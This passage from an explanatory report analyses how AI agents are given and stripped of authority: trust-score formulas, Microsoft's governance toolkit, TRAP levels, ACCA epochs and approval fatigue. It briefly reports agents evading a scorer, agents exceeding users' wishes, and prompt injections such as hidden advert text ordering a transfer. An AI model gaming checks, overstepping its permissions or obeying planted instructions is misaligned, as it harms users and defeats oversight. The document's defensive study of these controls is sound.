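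Courts also have safeguards that an access system lacks. A case takes months, the defendant can answer the accusation, and a higher court can correct a mistake. A judge model takes about a second, and often nobody reviews its result unless something goes wrong.

Judges and juries also know a good deal about why people steal, but the motives of AI agents can be much stranger. The Hugging Face attackers believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any solution they had reached by the wrong route, and much of what they did was meant to get round this check. According to METR, OpenAI hadn't implemented the check. The agents already knew how to work out the answers, and could have got full marks by submitting them. An investigator reasoning from what the agents stood to gain would have had trouble guessing why they acted as they did.

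### Reporting two results

Bhatia and Neuman propose that systems report the rule check and the intent check separately. The rule check would return a pass or a fail, and the intent check would return an estimate labelled as uncertain. A system would require a higher estimate for actions that are harder to reverse. They anticipate the objection that a score nobody can validate isn't worth reporting, and reply that the uncertainty exists either way and an explicit estimate at least lets the user see it.

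This answer is only partly convincing, because a number can also hide uncertainty. A clerk who sees 0.95 may take it for a measured probability, when it is one model's assessment of another model's action. The company could use three or four verbal grades instead, or show the evidence the judging model was given.

Some illustrative results for the accounts-payable agent show that the separation itself is useful. Suppose the rules cap each payment at the order amount and let the agent open any supplier's payment history.

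| Action | Rule check | Estimated fit with intent |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a €4,200 invoice that matches its order | Pass | 0.97 |
| Pay a €1,840 invoice that is €40 above its order because of an agreed delivery charge | Fail | 0.90 |
| Open the payment histories of 12 suppliers because an email asks for a "reconciliation" | Pass | 0.15 |
| Pay a €2,800 invoice that matches its order, for goods that never arrived | Pass | 0.95 |

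In the second action, the agent is probably doing what the company wants and the rule is too strict, so somebody in finance should consider changing it. In the third, the rules allow the action but the agent is probably serving somebody else's goal, so the security team should look at the email. If the system counted a pass as 1 and a fail as 0 and averaged the columns, the second action would score 0.45 and the third 0.58, even though the third is more dangerous. The payment for missing goods passes both checks, just as it fitted both the loose and the tight purpose.

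## Combining the signals into a trust score

The enforcement point has to allow, hold or refuse each call, so the system must combine its signals into one decision, even if it reports the rule check and the estimate of intent separately. A trust score does this with a formula. Two companies that collect identical signals can reach opposite decisions if they use different formulas.

### Averages, products and minimums

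In an illustrative scoring of the emailed request to change a supplier's bank details, the security team rates four signals from 0 to 1 and allows any action that scores at least 0.6. Provenance gets 0.4 because the request came from outside the company. Fit with purpose gets 0.7 because the agent's loosely defined purpose covers supplier queries but doesn't mention bank accounts. Normal behaviour gets 0.9 because the agent is changing a single record on a Tuesday morning, and tool trust gets 1.0 because the supplier database belongs to the company.

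| Method | Calculation | Score | Decision at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0) ÷ 4 | 0.75 | Allow |
| Product | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 1.0 | 0.252 | Refuse |
| Minimum | Lowest of the four | 0.4 | Refuse |

The company's fixed rule sends this change to a person whatever the score. The same arithmetic applies to calls that no such rule covers.

An average also counts signals that are unrelated to the danger. The database gets 1.0 no matter who sent the email, yet including it raises the average from 0.67 to 0.75. Giving provenance more weight lowers the score, but if the other three signals share the remaining weight equally, provenance needs more than 57% of the total to bring the score below 0.6. At that weight, the score depends mostly on provenance.

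Multiplying the signals means that every imperfect signal the team adds lowers the score, even if it is only slightly imperfect. Ten signals at 0.95 each give 0.599, so the system would refuse an action that had almost nothing wrong with it. This effect partly explains the refusal in the table, since the bank-details request scores well above 0.13, the product of four signals at 0.6 each. The team would therefore have to reset the threshold whenever it added a signal. Multiplying can also lower the score twice for one fact, for example if the outside email reduces both provenance and fit with purpose.

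Using the lowest signal as the trust score makes a block easy to explain to the person whose work it stops, because that signal is the reason. But an action with one signal at 0.4 and three perfect ones gets the same score as an action with all four at 0.4, and one badly tuned detector can stop all the agent's work.

An honest supplier and a thief would get similar ratings, so averaging the ratings would let both through, while multiplying them or taking the lowest would stop both.

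### Trust divided by action risk

Shi and colleagues multiply their trust signals, then divide by action risk, which is the highest of their three damage ratings:

trust in beliefs = provenance × certainty × consistency

trust in intention = tool trust × safety of the tool's expected output

safety ratio = trust in beliefs × trust in intention ÷ action risk

The agent may act on its own only if the ratio of trust to action risk reaches a threshold. The Doubao phone example, in which an agent tried to buy tickets, sets trust in beliefs at 1.0 because the owner had clearly asked for the tickets. Trust in the tool is 0.9, and trust in the plan is 0.2 because the agent tapped too fast. Action risk is 0.9 because the apps handle payments. The ratio is 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.2 ÷ 0.9 = 0.2, which is below the threshold of 1.2.

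The signals seem to have detected a problem, but they made no difference to the decision. With risk at 0.9, even full trust gives 1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11, which is below 1.2. The remedy Shi and colleagues suggest, adding random delays between taps, would also fail because it could raise the 0.2 to 1.0 at best, bringing the ratio to 1.0.

The other example has the same flaw. An advertisement contains an instruction, in text too small for people to see, for the agent to transfer 100 to a stranger's account. Provenance is 0.1, confidence in reading the text is 0.9, trust in the intention is 0.3, and risk is 1.0, so the ratio is 0.027 against a threshold of 1.5. Even if the first three values were all 1.0, the ratio would be only 1.0 and the transfer would still be blocked. Neither example shows that the formula can separate good actions from bad ones of the same kind.

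The components also change meaning between the definitions and the examples. Shi and colleagues define the safety of a tool's output as the chance that the returned text will contaminate the agent's later reasoning, but the 0.2 in the ticket example measures tapping speed. The 0.3 in the advertisement example reflects whether a transfer fits what the user was doing, which the formula doesn't include. This omission is serious because an intent-based score is supposed to add fit with purpose.

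The formula would also stop the accounts-payable agent from doing its ordinary work. A payment to an account on file has an action risk of 3 out of 5, or 0.6, so it needs trust of at least 0.72. Invoices come from outside the company, and a provenance score of 0.4 would cap trust at 0.4, so every invoice would fail. Raising provenance to 0.8 for known suppliers would fix that, but invoices sent by a thief from a supplier's hacked mailbox would also get 0.8.

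A score of 3 out of 5 could just as naturally convert to 0.5 as to 0.6, because 3 is the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 5. With 0.5, the payment would need trust of only 0.60. However, Shi and colleagues offer their framework as a way to organise research rather than as a design to install.

### Counting the agent's past actions

A score can also take account of how the agent's earlier actions turned out. Beta reputation, a formula that researchers proposed for online trading, does this by counting:

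score = (good actions + 1) ÷ (good actions + bad actions + 2)

A new agent scores 0.5. The added numbers work like a starting record of one good action and one bad one, so a single success raises the score to 0.67 instead of 1. If every action has the same unknown chance of being good, and all values of that chance seemed equally likely at the start, the score is exactly the probability that the next action will be good.

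After 200 good actions, the score is 201 ÷ 202, or 0.995. One bad action lowers it to 201 ÷ 203, or 0.990. The score would fall below 0.6 only after 134 bad actions in a row.

This is a reasonable response to a random slip, since an agent that fails once in 201 actions is still reliable. It is a poor response when a planted instruction or a new model suddenly changes the agent's behaviour, because the old record is then no longer a useful guide to what the agent will do. The formula assumes that the chance of a good action stays the same, and prompt injection breaks that assumption.

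### What forgetting changes

The usual remedy is to give old evidence less weight. Before adding each new action, the system multiplies both counts by a factor below 1. With a factor of 0.95, an action's weight falls from 1 to 0.60 after ten more actions and to almost zero after 100. The weights of all recorded actions never add up to more than 20.

| Forgetting factor | After 200 good actions | After one bad action | Good actions needed to undo half the drop |
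|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.995 | 0.990 | 68 |
| 0.95 | 0.955 | 0.909 | 14 |
| 0.80 | 0.857 | 0.714 | 4 |

Forgetting makes a new bad action lower the score more, but the effect fades sooner. It also caps the score. With a factor of 0.80, an agent with a spotless record never scores above 0.857, so a threshold of 0.9 would permanently exclude it. A thief may need only one bad payment, and one leaves the score above 0.6 even with the fastest forgetting in the table.

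Evidence of fraud can also arrive late. The system would count the payment on the forged invoice as good until the real supplier complained, perhaps a month and 1,200 invoices later. Correcting the old entry then would barely change the trust score, because the entry would have lost almost all its weight. The company should instead enter the fraud as new evidence on the day it learns of it.

Some systems instead lower the score as time passes. The TypeScript version of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit starts an agent at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, adds 0.05 for a success and subtracts 0.1 for a failure. It also multiplies the score by 0.95 for each idle hour. If the accounts-payable agent stopped at 6 p.m. with a perfect score, it would have 0.49 at 8 the next morning. Over a weekend, inactivity alone would lower its score to 0.04, well within the "untrusted" range.

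Forgetting in beta reputation moves an idle agent's score back towards 0.5, the score of an unknown agent, whereas Microsoft's rule moves it towards zero, the score of an agent that keeps failing. Inactivity is a reason to be less sure about an agent, but it is hardly evidence of misconduct. The factor is adjustable, and with a factor of 0.99, the agent would still be at 0.54 after the weekend.

### Microsoft's score from 0 to 1,000

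The main trust score in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit runs from 0 to 1,000 and has five tiers. *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, published by Microsoft in April 2026, argues that classing agents only as trusted or untrusted is too crude when they keep changing. Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* calculates the score as a weighted average of four parts, each also scored from 0 to 1,000. The last column below is calculated from the weights.

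| Part | Weight | Example of a deduction from the part | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with policy | 0.35 | 50 points for a violation | 17.5 points |
| Task success | 0.25 | 100 points for a failed task | 25 points |
| Behaviour | 0.25 | 200 points for an anomaly | 50 points |
| Identity | 0.15 | 200 points for expired credentials | 30 points |

A registered agent with a verified sponsor, the person accountable for it, starts with a score of 600. Without a sponsor it starts at 450, and an unregistered agent that the company discovers on its network starts at 200. Scores can rise by at most 50 points a day, and an agent needs seven days of observation before it can move up a tier. These limits make it harder to build up a good record quickly and then abuse it, but they don't help against somebody who hijacks an agent whose record is already good.

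After a week without activity, an agent loses two points a day, for a total of 46 by day 30. The guide's formula calls its result "daily_decay", but the result is the running total, so a developer who subtracted it every day would take off 552 points by day 30. Under the guide, an agent with 700 points or more also cannot decay below 500. By contrast, Microsoft describes in an April 2026 blog post an agent that goes silent and gradually becomes untrusted, a label that applies only to scores below 300 in the guide.

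Because the score is an average, high marks on other signals can hide a very low one. An agent with 0 for behaviour and 1,000 for everything else gets 750, which puts it in the "trusted" tier. Microsoft sensibly doesn't rely on the average alone. An anomaly can also trigger quarantine, which suspends the agent whatever its score, so the protection against the worst behaviour comes from quarantine rather than the score.

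Neither the score nor the veto would catch the forged invoice, and the payment to the thief would count as another success. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* acknowledges the gaps behind this. The toolkit doesn't detect planted instructions that corrupt an agent's reasoning, check the provenance of documents the agent retrieves, or recognise a harmful sequence of individually allowed actions. For example, an agent with permission to read the customer database and post to Slack could publish the customer list.

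Two of the stated limitations affect the inputs to the score. The toolkit's audit log records what an agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not whether the action achieved anything, so a company needs other evidence to judge task success. The toolkit also allows every action by default if nobody loads a policy, so an agent with no rules to break would have perfect compliance by the guide's definition.

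### One scale, several scores

The toolkit's documents are inconsistent about what the trust score contains. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), a draft specification, uses five parts: policy compliance and security posture at 25% each, output quality at 20%, and efficient use of resources and cooperation with other agents at 15% each. A new agent starts at 500 in the specification, at 600 or 450 in the calibration guide if it has registered, and below 400 according to Microsoft's blog post. With the weights applied, the four parts in the guide's sample report add up to 772.5, but the report gives a total of 750.

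Some of these inconsistencies may be normal for a young project, and customers can change the settings. But a score of 700 may mean different things in different deployments. The IETF's *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), a draft specification for agent trust scores, covers their range, dimensions and freshness, and gives guidance on computing them. Agreeing on the range alone would do little to make scores comparable, since Microsoft's two documents already use the same one.

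A tutorial on the .NET version, *Agent Governance Toolkit の Agent Trust によるエージェント信頼性管理*, shows how much can depend on the person who writes the code. Its weather agent starts with a score of 500, which meets the threshold, so it can report the weather in Tokyo. The program then subtracts 150 points for an "unusual data access pattern", and the agent can no longer report the weather in Seattle. The tutorial simulates this warning to demonstrate the block, so anyone adapting the code for real use would have to supply a detector and a reason for choosing 150.

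### Agentic-ZTA

Microsoft's toolkit scores AI agents with ordinary code, whereas *Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to score access requests. The paper tests this form of zero trust architecture (ZTA) on a simulated military network in which drones, sensors and command systems from several countries share data.

One agent acts as the policy engine and passes each request to specialists. The "core" specialists check identity, digital certificates and signs of attack, and any of them can refuse the request outright. If none does, supporting specialists check other matters, such as the state of the device and the data access policy. Each specialist returns a trust score and its own confidence in that score, both from 0 to 1. The system combines them in a weighted average:

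trust = sum of (confidence × score) ÷ sum of confidences

The request passes if the trust score reaches the threshold for the destination zone, such as 0.70 for a less sensitive zone or 0.85 for a more sensitive one.

In the worked example from Roy and colleagues, four specialists approve a drone's request to write to a shared data store. All give a score of 1.0, so the confidence-weighted average is 1.0 whatever their confidence. Confidence affects the average only when the scores differ. If the data policy specialist had instead given 0.2 with its actual confidence of 0.95, the average would be 0.77, enough for only the less sensitive zone. With a confidence of 0.30, the average would be 0.91, enough for both zones. A serious doubt therefore has little effect on the average if the specialist isn't sure of it. Yet even an uncertain warning of fraud might be a good reason to delay a payment.

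The veto makes up for some of this. In another example, a drone presents a copied certificate. The certificate specialist finds it valid, but the identity specialist detects that the same certificate is in use in a second session and refuses the request. Suppose the system had averaged the scores instead, and two supporting specialists had each given 1.0 with a confidence of 0.80. The result would have been 0.80, and the drone would have got into a zone with a threshold of 0.70.

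Roy and colleagues tested the system on 160 synthetic requests. Half complied with the policy, and the other half had faults such as failed login checks, outdated software or several sessions at once. The specialists all used the same model, Llama 3.1, on a machine without a graphics processor. The system decided 95.0% of the requests correctly. It let through three requests that it should have refused and refused five that it should have allowed. (The printed breakdown adds up to 78 bad and 82 good requests instead of 80 of each, which barely changes the rates.)

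A set of ordinary if-then rules, written from the same policies, got all 160 right. The rules took 0.7 milliseconds on a request that took the agents about 46 seconds. The agents took 134 seconds on a request they approved. At that speed, checking the accounts-payable agent's 240 daily calls one after another would take nearly nine hours. A graphics processor would probably make the agents much faster, but nobody has measured by how much.

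The test favored fixed rules because every fault was a recorded fact, such as an invalid certificate, that needed no interpretation. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence against agents than it appears. Roy and colleagues argue that agents can respond to new threats, explain their decisions, and work without an administrator writing each rule. These may be real advantages, but the test included no new kinds of threat. For now, the test is evidence that language models can apply clear rules almost as well as a short program can, but much more slowly.

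They also did not test prompt injection, although every specialist reads details of the request. Their design is meant to ensure that one compromised specialist can block access but cannot grant it alone. That protection is weaker when all the specialists run on the same model, since text that fools one may fool the rest.

### Which numbers come from data

A formula can make a guess look like a measurement. The table separates the two for the scores described here.

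| Score | Chosen by people | Produced by a model | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Every trust and risk value in the examples, and the thresholds | – | – |
| Beta reputation | The starting record and the forgetting factor | – | Good and bad actions |
| Microsoft's calibration guide | Weights, deductions, starting scores, decay and tiers | – | Violations, failures and anomalies |
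| Agentic-ZTA | Thresholds, and which specialists have a veto | Scores and confidences | – |

Shi and colleagues list benchmarks that could supply values for five of their components, but don't use them in their examples. Microsoft gives no data to support weighting compliance at 0.35 rather than, say, 0.20. Agentic-ZTA's 95% accuracy is for the whole system, so it doesn't show that a specialist with a confidence of 0.95 is right more often than one with 0.70.

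A company could measure a signal's weight by comparing how often the signal appears in fraudulent and honest requests. Suppose a lookalike sender's address appears in 60% of fraudulent requests to change bank details and 0.1% of honest ones, making it 600 times as common in fraud. If one in 50 requests to change bank details is fraudulent, the odds of fraud are 1 to 49 before the system checks the address. A lookalike address raises them to 600 to 49, a probability of about 92%. Use of the supplier database is equally common in fraudulent and honest requests, so it leaves the odds unchanged, although it raised the score in the simple average.

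If one payment in 2,000 is fraudulent, the invented company would see seven or eight fraudulent payments a year. That is too few to estimate several weights, especially when signals tend to occur together. The company would have to choose most of the weights by hand at first, and it should record who chose each one and why, so that somebody can correct them as evidence comes in.

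## Turning the score into permissions

A single threshold would only let the system allow or refuse an action, so Shi and colleagues propose two thresholds for the ratio of trust to action risk. If the ratio reaches the higher threshold, the action goes ahead without interruption. If it falls between the two, the system pauses the action, warns the user and waits for explicit consent. If it is below the lower threshold, the system blocks the action and raises a security alert.

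### Allow, ask, reduce or block

A company can also reduce the agent's permissions, which affects later calls as well as the current one. For the accounts-payable agent, the four responses might work like this (the cases are illustrative):

| Response | Case | Current call | Later calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | A €4,200 invoice matches its order | Goes ahead | No change |
| Ask a person | An invoice is €40 above its order | Waits for a clerk | No change |
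| Reduce permissions | The agent has just read a message containing a hidden instruction | Must meet the new limits | Payment limit falls from €10,000 to €1,000 |
| Block | An email asks for 12 suppliers' payment histories | Fails | No change, but the security team gets an alert |

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* describes a design called ACCA, which separates holding an action from escalating it. A held action waits for a missing condition, such as a delivery record from the warehouse, while an escalated action waits for somebody's decision. That person may need options beyond approving or rejecting the action. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents let a person either confirm an action or take back control and change its details before it runs. Taking back control would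 let a clerk correct the invoice that is €40 too high.

An agent can keep working after one of its calls is blocked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that acts as a classifier and checks the riskier tool calls made by the company's coding agent. When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path rather than work around the block, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks a person.

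This approach is less suitable when the agent may be following a thief's instructions, because the thief can learn from each refusal what to change. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. If every attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. The real figure may be lower, since the classifier would probably give similar attempts the same answer. For payments, the company could pass the invoice to a clerk after the first refusal.

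The score also has to fit around the fixed rules. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) applies deny rules first, then allow rules, and sends everything else to a person. The score belongs in the third stage, where it can settle some of the remaining calls before they reach a person.

### Authority levels

Reducing permissions one at a time soon becomes hard to follow, so a system can use authority levels instead. An authority level is one of a few ordered sets of permissions that an agent can hold at a given moment. Shihab, Felde and colleagues study a policy with six levels in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026). They don't assign permissions to the levels, so the last column below is illustrative.

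| Level | Score | What the accounts-payable agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 0.20 | Nothing |
| 1 | 0.20 to 0.35 | Read the mailbox and purchase orders |
| 2 | 0.35 to 0.50 | Also draft emails and payments for a clerk to send |
| 3 | 0.50 to 0.65 | Also email suppliers, and pay up to €1,000 to accounts on file |
| 4 | 0.65 to 0.80 | Also pay up to €10,000 to accounts on file |
| 5 | 0.80 or more | Also open any supplier's payment history |

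If the level depended only on the current score, an agent whose score moved between 0.64 and 0.66 would keep switching between levels 3 and 4. It could pay a €4,200 invoice at one moment and not at the next, although nothing important had changed.

Thermostats have the same problem. A heating system that switched on and off at exactly 20°C would switch constantly, so designers leave a gap. The heating might come on at 19°C and go off at 21°C. At 20°C, it stays on or off, whichever it was before. To avoid flickering, an authority rule must similarly store the agent's current level.

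### The policy, line by line

Shihab and colleagues call their rule the Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy (TRAP). At regular intervals, it combines three numbers between 0 and 1 into a readiness score:

readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

Trust is the current estimate of the agent's trustworthiness, stability measures how steadily it operates, and risk reflects its surroundings. With trust at 0.80, stability at 0.70 and risk at 0.20, readiness is 0.40 + 0.21 − 0.04 = 0.57, which maps to level 3.

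The agent starts at the level that its first readiness score maps to, and a counter starts at zero. At each later interval, the system applies the first of these cases that fits:

1. **Restrict.** If readiness has fallen by more than 0.10 since the previous interval, the agent drops at once to the level its new readiness maps to. If it already holds a lower level, it stays there. The counter returns to zero.
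2. **Raise.** Otherwise, if readiness is at least 0.05 above the top of the current level's band, the counter goes up by one. When it reaches three, the agent rises one level and the counter returns to zero.
3. **Hold.** Otherwise, the level stays the same and the counter returns to zero.

An invented sequence shows the three cases at work:

| Interval | Readiness | Case | Counter | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
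| 1 | 0.60 | Start | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.71 | Raise | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.72 | Raise | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.69 | Hold | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.71 | Raise | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.72 | Raise | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 0.73 | Raise | 3, then 0 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.45 | Restrict | 0 | 2 |

The level 3 band ends at 0.65, so the agent needs three readings in a row of at least 0.70 to reach level 4. The reading of 0.69 in the fourth interval makes it start again. In the eighth interval it loses two levels at once, and getting them back will take at least six good readings. Levels are deliberately slower to regain than to lose, because one payment at too high a level could cost the company €10,000, while a day at too low a level takes up some of a clerk's time.

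Shihab and colleagues chose the weights and limits by judgement, without fitting them to data. With these values, an agent with perfect trust and stability and no risk has a readiness of only 0.80. It needs 0.85 to rise from level 4 to level 5, so no agent can earn the top level, and a company that copied these numbers would have only five working levels.

### What happened after a sudden fall

Shihab and colleagues tested the policy on 100 synthetic traces, each a sequence of 100 readings of trust, stability and risk. Conditions were steady for the first 40 intervals, then trust fell by between 0.20 and 0.40, stability fell by less, and risk rose sharply. Recovery began 20 intervals later. The test involved no real agents, and the levels were not tied to any permissions.

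The most informative of several comparisons on the same traces was between TRAP and a symmetric rule, which requires three readings in a row to lower a level as well as to raise one. TRAP restricted the agent in the same interval that conditions worsened, while the symmetric rule took two intervals longer. As a result, the agent had more authority than its readiness supported for an average of 0.81 of the 20 bad intervals under TRAP, compared with 9.79 under the symmetric rule.

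TRAP also started raising levels sooner once conditions improved, after 10.7 intervals instead of 17.1, but the two rules tied on 65 of the 99 traces on which both raised the agent again. The study also measured recovery by the first rise of a single level. An agent at level 0 needs readiness of only 0.25 to begin rising, while one at level 1 needs 0.40, so TRAP probably looked quicker partly because it had lowered some agents further. The early rises also had a drawback, since trust was still below 0.60 for 55.5% of TRAP's rises after recovery began, compared with 48.0% for the symmetric rule.

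Combining the three signals helped. A version of TRAP that used only risk began raising agents' permissions after 2.3 intervals, but 24% of its increases came during the bad period. The version that used the combined score made none during that period.

### What happened after a slow one

In a later experiment, Shihab and colleagues spread the same decline over 5, 10 or 20 intervals. The table gives the average number of intervals, out of 20, in which the agent held too much authority.

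| Rule | Sudden fall | Over 5 intervals | Over 10 intervals | Over 20 intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level never changes | 19.85 | 19.05 | 17.89 | 15.41 |
| Symmetric | 9.79 | 10.12 | 10.28 | 9.85 |
| TRAP | 0.81 | 18.92 | 18.15 | 15.89 |

TRAP did about as badly as doing nothing. It lowered the level on only four traces, all in the five-interval version, where one step happened to exceed 0.10. Its figure improves for the longest decline only because readiness takes longer to drop below the agent's current level.

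This happens because the first case of the policy depends on how fast readiness falls, not on how low it gets. Suppose the accounts-payable agent is at level 4 and its readiness falls from 0.70 to 0.30 in steps of 0.05. The table shows what happens during this decline under TRAP, the symmetric rule, and a version of TRAP with an extra trigger.

| Readiness | Level it maps to | TRAP | Symmetric rule | TRAP with extra trigger |
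|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.65 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.60 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.55 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.45 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.40 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.35 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

No single step exceeds 0.10, so TRAP leaves the agent at level 4. The agent can still pay €10,000, even though its readiness only supports reading the mailbox. The symmetric rule does better but ends one level too high, because readiness must fall more than 0.05 below a band before the rule counts the drop.

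Shihab and colleagues suggest the extra trigger as a repair. It is a fallback that depends on how low readiness is, and they have not tested it or given its details. The version in the table lowers the agent to the mapped level after three consecutive readings below its current band, so two more readings of 0.30 would bring it down to level 1. The immediate restriction after a sudden fall would not change.

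A limit below 0.10 would catch some slow declines but miss even slower ones, and ordinary noise would trigger more restrictions. The experiments are little help in choosing the limit, because values of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 gave identical restriction delays and recovery times. The sudden fall averaged about 0.31 and exceeded all three.

The interval between readings matters as much as the limit. If the system took a reading at every tool call, the decline from 0.70 to 0.30 would be spread over eight calls, or two invoices. With one reading per invoice, the scores would be 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30, and TRAP would respond to each fall of 0.20 by lowering the agent, first to level 3 and then to level 1. Less frequent readings can therefore detect a slow decline that frequent ones miss, but the agent may make several calls before the next reading.

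### Identical agents at different levels

Permission levels depend on an agent's history, so two agents with the same readiness can hold different levels. A new agent that starts with readiness of 0.30 gets level 1, while the agent in the slow decline still holds level 4 at the same readiness. If nothing changes, both will keep their levels indefinitely, because the first must reach 0.40 to move up and the second moves down only if its readiness falls suddenly.

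Shihab and colleagues describe two agents that each have trust of 0.68, stability of 0.76 and risk of 0.16, giving readiness of 0.536. One holds level 0 and the other level 3. Under the published rule, if both scores stayed the same, the first agent would reach level 2 after at most six more readings. It would then remain one level below the other permanently, because level 3 requires readiness of 0.55.

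Some difference of this kind is reasonable. An agent that has just recovered from a failure should have to show more than one good reading, and without memory its permissions could switch back and forth whenever its score hovered near a threshold. But in the slow decline, memory lets the agent keep its level after its readiness has deteriorated. An administrator who sees "level 4" on a dashboard can't tell whether the agent is doing well now or did well last week. The dashboard should show current readiness beside the level, and the log should record which reading last changed the level.

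### Permission that goes stale

The system can lower an agent's level correctly but too late to stop work already in progress. Suppose an agent at level 4 prepares a €7,500 payment at 10 a.m., and the payment waits for the 4 p.m. payment run. At 2 p.m. the agent reads a suspicious message and the system lowers it to level 2. If the payment system treats everything in the queue as approved, the €7,500 goes out under a permission the agent no longer has.

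OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, calls a similar problem "Workflow Authorization Drift". In its example, a procurement agent gets approval for a purchase. The user's spending limit then drops, but the purchase continues under the old approval.

ACCA deals with this by giving the agent's authority a version number, called an authority epoch, which goes up by one whenever the authority changes. Every approval carries the epoch in which the system issued it. An enforcement point near the end of the process compares that number with the current one and blocks the action if they differ. The system may then reconsider the action under the new limits. In the example, the 10 a.m. payment might carry epoch 41. By 4 p.m. the current epoch would be 42, and the payment would go back for a new decision.

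An approval can become invalid even when the agent's authority hasn't changed. ACCA's example is a trading agent with a limit of $10,000 per order. The compliance department clears an order for $8,000, then withdraws its clearance while the order is in a queue. The limit is still $10,000, so the epoch stays the same and the order passes the first check. The design therefore includes an optional second version number, which advances when facts supporting particular approvals change. For the accounts-payable agent, one such fact would be that the purchase order is still open.

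The protection depends on when the comparison takes place. If it happens only when the agent submits its request, it will miss any change in authority while the request is queued. Checking just before the payment goes to the bank leaves a short gap in which the authority could still change. To close that gap, the comparison and the payment must happen as a single indivisible step. The company can arrange this for changes to its own database, but a transfer would require the bank's cooperation. A new epoch can't stop a payment once the bank has irrevocably accepted it.

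In a test on a simulated trading system, ACCA's gateway rejected an order approved under epoch 1 after the epoch had moved to 2, and nothing reached the broker. When only a dashboard's colour theme changed, the epoch stayed the same and the order went through. In another test, an unfamiliar market reduced the agent's order limit from $10,000 to $1,000 and ended its live trading, although the agent was unchanged. When market conditions returned to normal, the agent regained its previous authority, but under epoch 3, so an order left over from epoch 1 would still need a new decision.

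These tests used a local gateway and a simulated broker, so they don't show what would happen in the gap before an outside company accepts an order. The method also works only if the system detects that authority should change. During the slow decline, TRAP would never lower the agent's level, so the epoch would never advance and every queued payment would pass the check.

### How carefully people read approval requests

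Sending more calls to a person protects the company only if the person reads them. Researchers use the term "approval fatigue" for the habit of approving requests without looking closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of the approved commands were probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that people were careless.

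A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one of the prompts in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that it allowed, so using both would have stopped 89.6%.

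Anthropic was promoting the classifier when it published these figures. The testers also knew they were in a test environment, and developers protecting their own files might be more careful. But the stakes were equally low throughout a session, so low stakes alone don't explain why testers got worse. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

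The information in the prompt matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damage to files by AI agents and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking them, and in 31 the prompt hadn't given them enough information (some reports involved both). For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. A payment prompt that showed only "Pay invoice 4471, €4,200?" would also tell the user too little. It should include the account number and whether it matches the supplier's record.

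People may pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, but only 3% of its requests for individual permissions. A plan gives people more to disagree with, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the company could show a clerk the whole payment run once a day, with unusual items at the top, instead of interrupting the clerk for each one.

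*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares other ways to reduce interruptions. An "always allow" button reduces them but gradually widens what the agent may do unchecked. Running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access, cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic. But sandboxing depends on correct configuration and does little for an agent whose job is to make external payments. The paper favours screening that adapts to risk, but found no product using it as of May 2026. Anthropic's classifier, which became the default on several plans in August, comes close to this approach.

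Even attentive reviewers disagree about which actions are risky. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) had people label 125 agent actions and measured their agreement at 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper treats human attention as a limited resource. Based on modelling rather than a study of people at work, it suggests that a system sending a reviewer 500 actions a day may be less safe than one sending five.

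An attacker can also exploit reviewers' fatigue. The *Singapore Consensus* cites research in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks meant to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. A thief could send the accounts department dozens of odd but legitimate-looking invoices before the forged one.

A company can check whether reviewers examine requests before approving them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if people approve requests as a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the policy claims. The paper recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a request. It also recommends planting requests that look normal but contain a serious error, and blocking them before they take effect. The invented company could plant one payment with a wrong account number each week and count how often the clerk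 notices.

### Tying thresholds to reversibility

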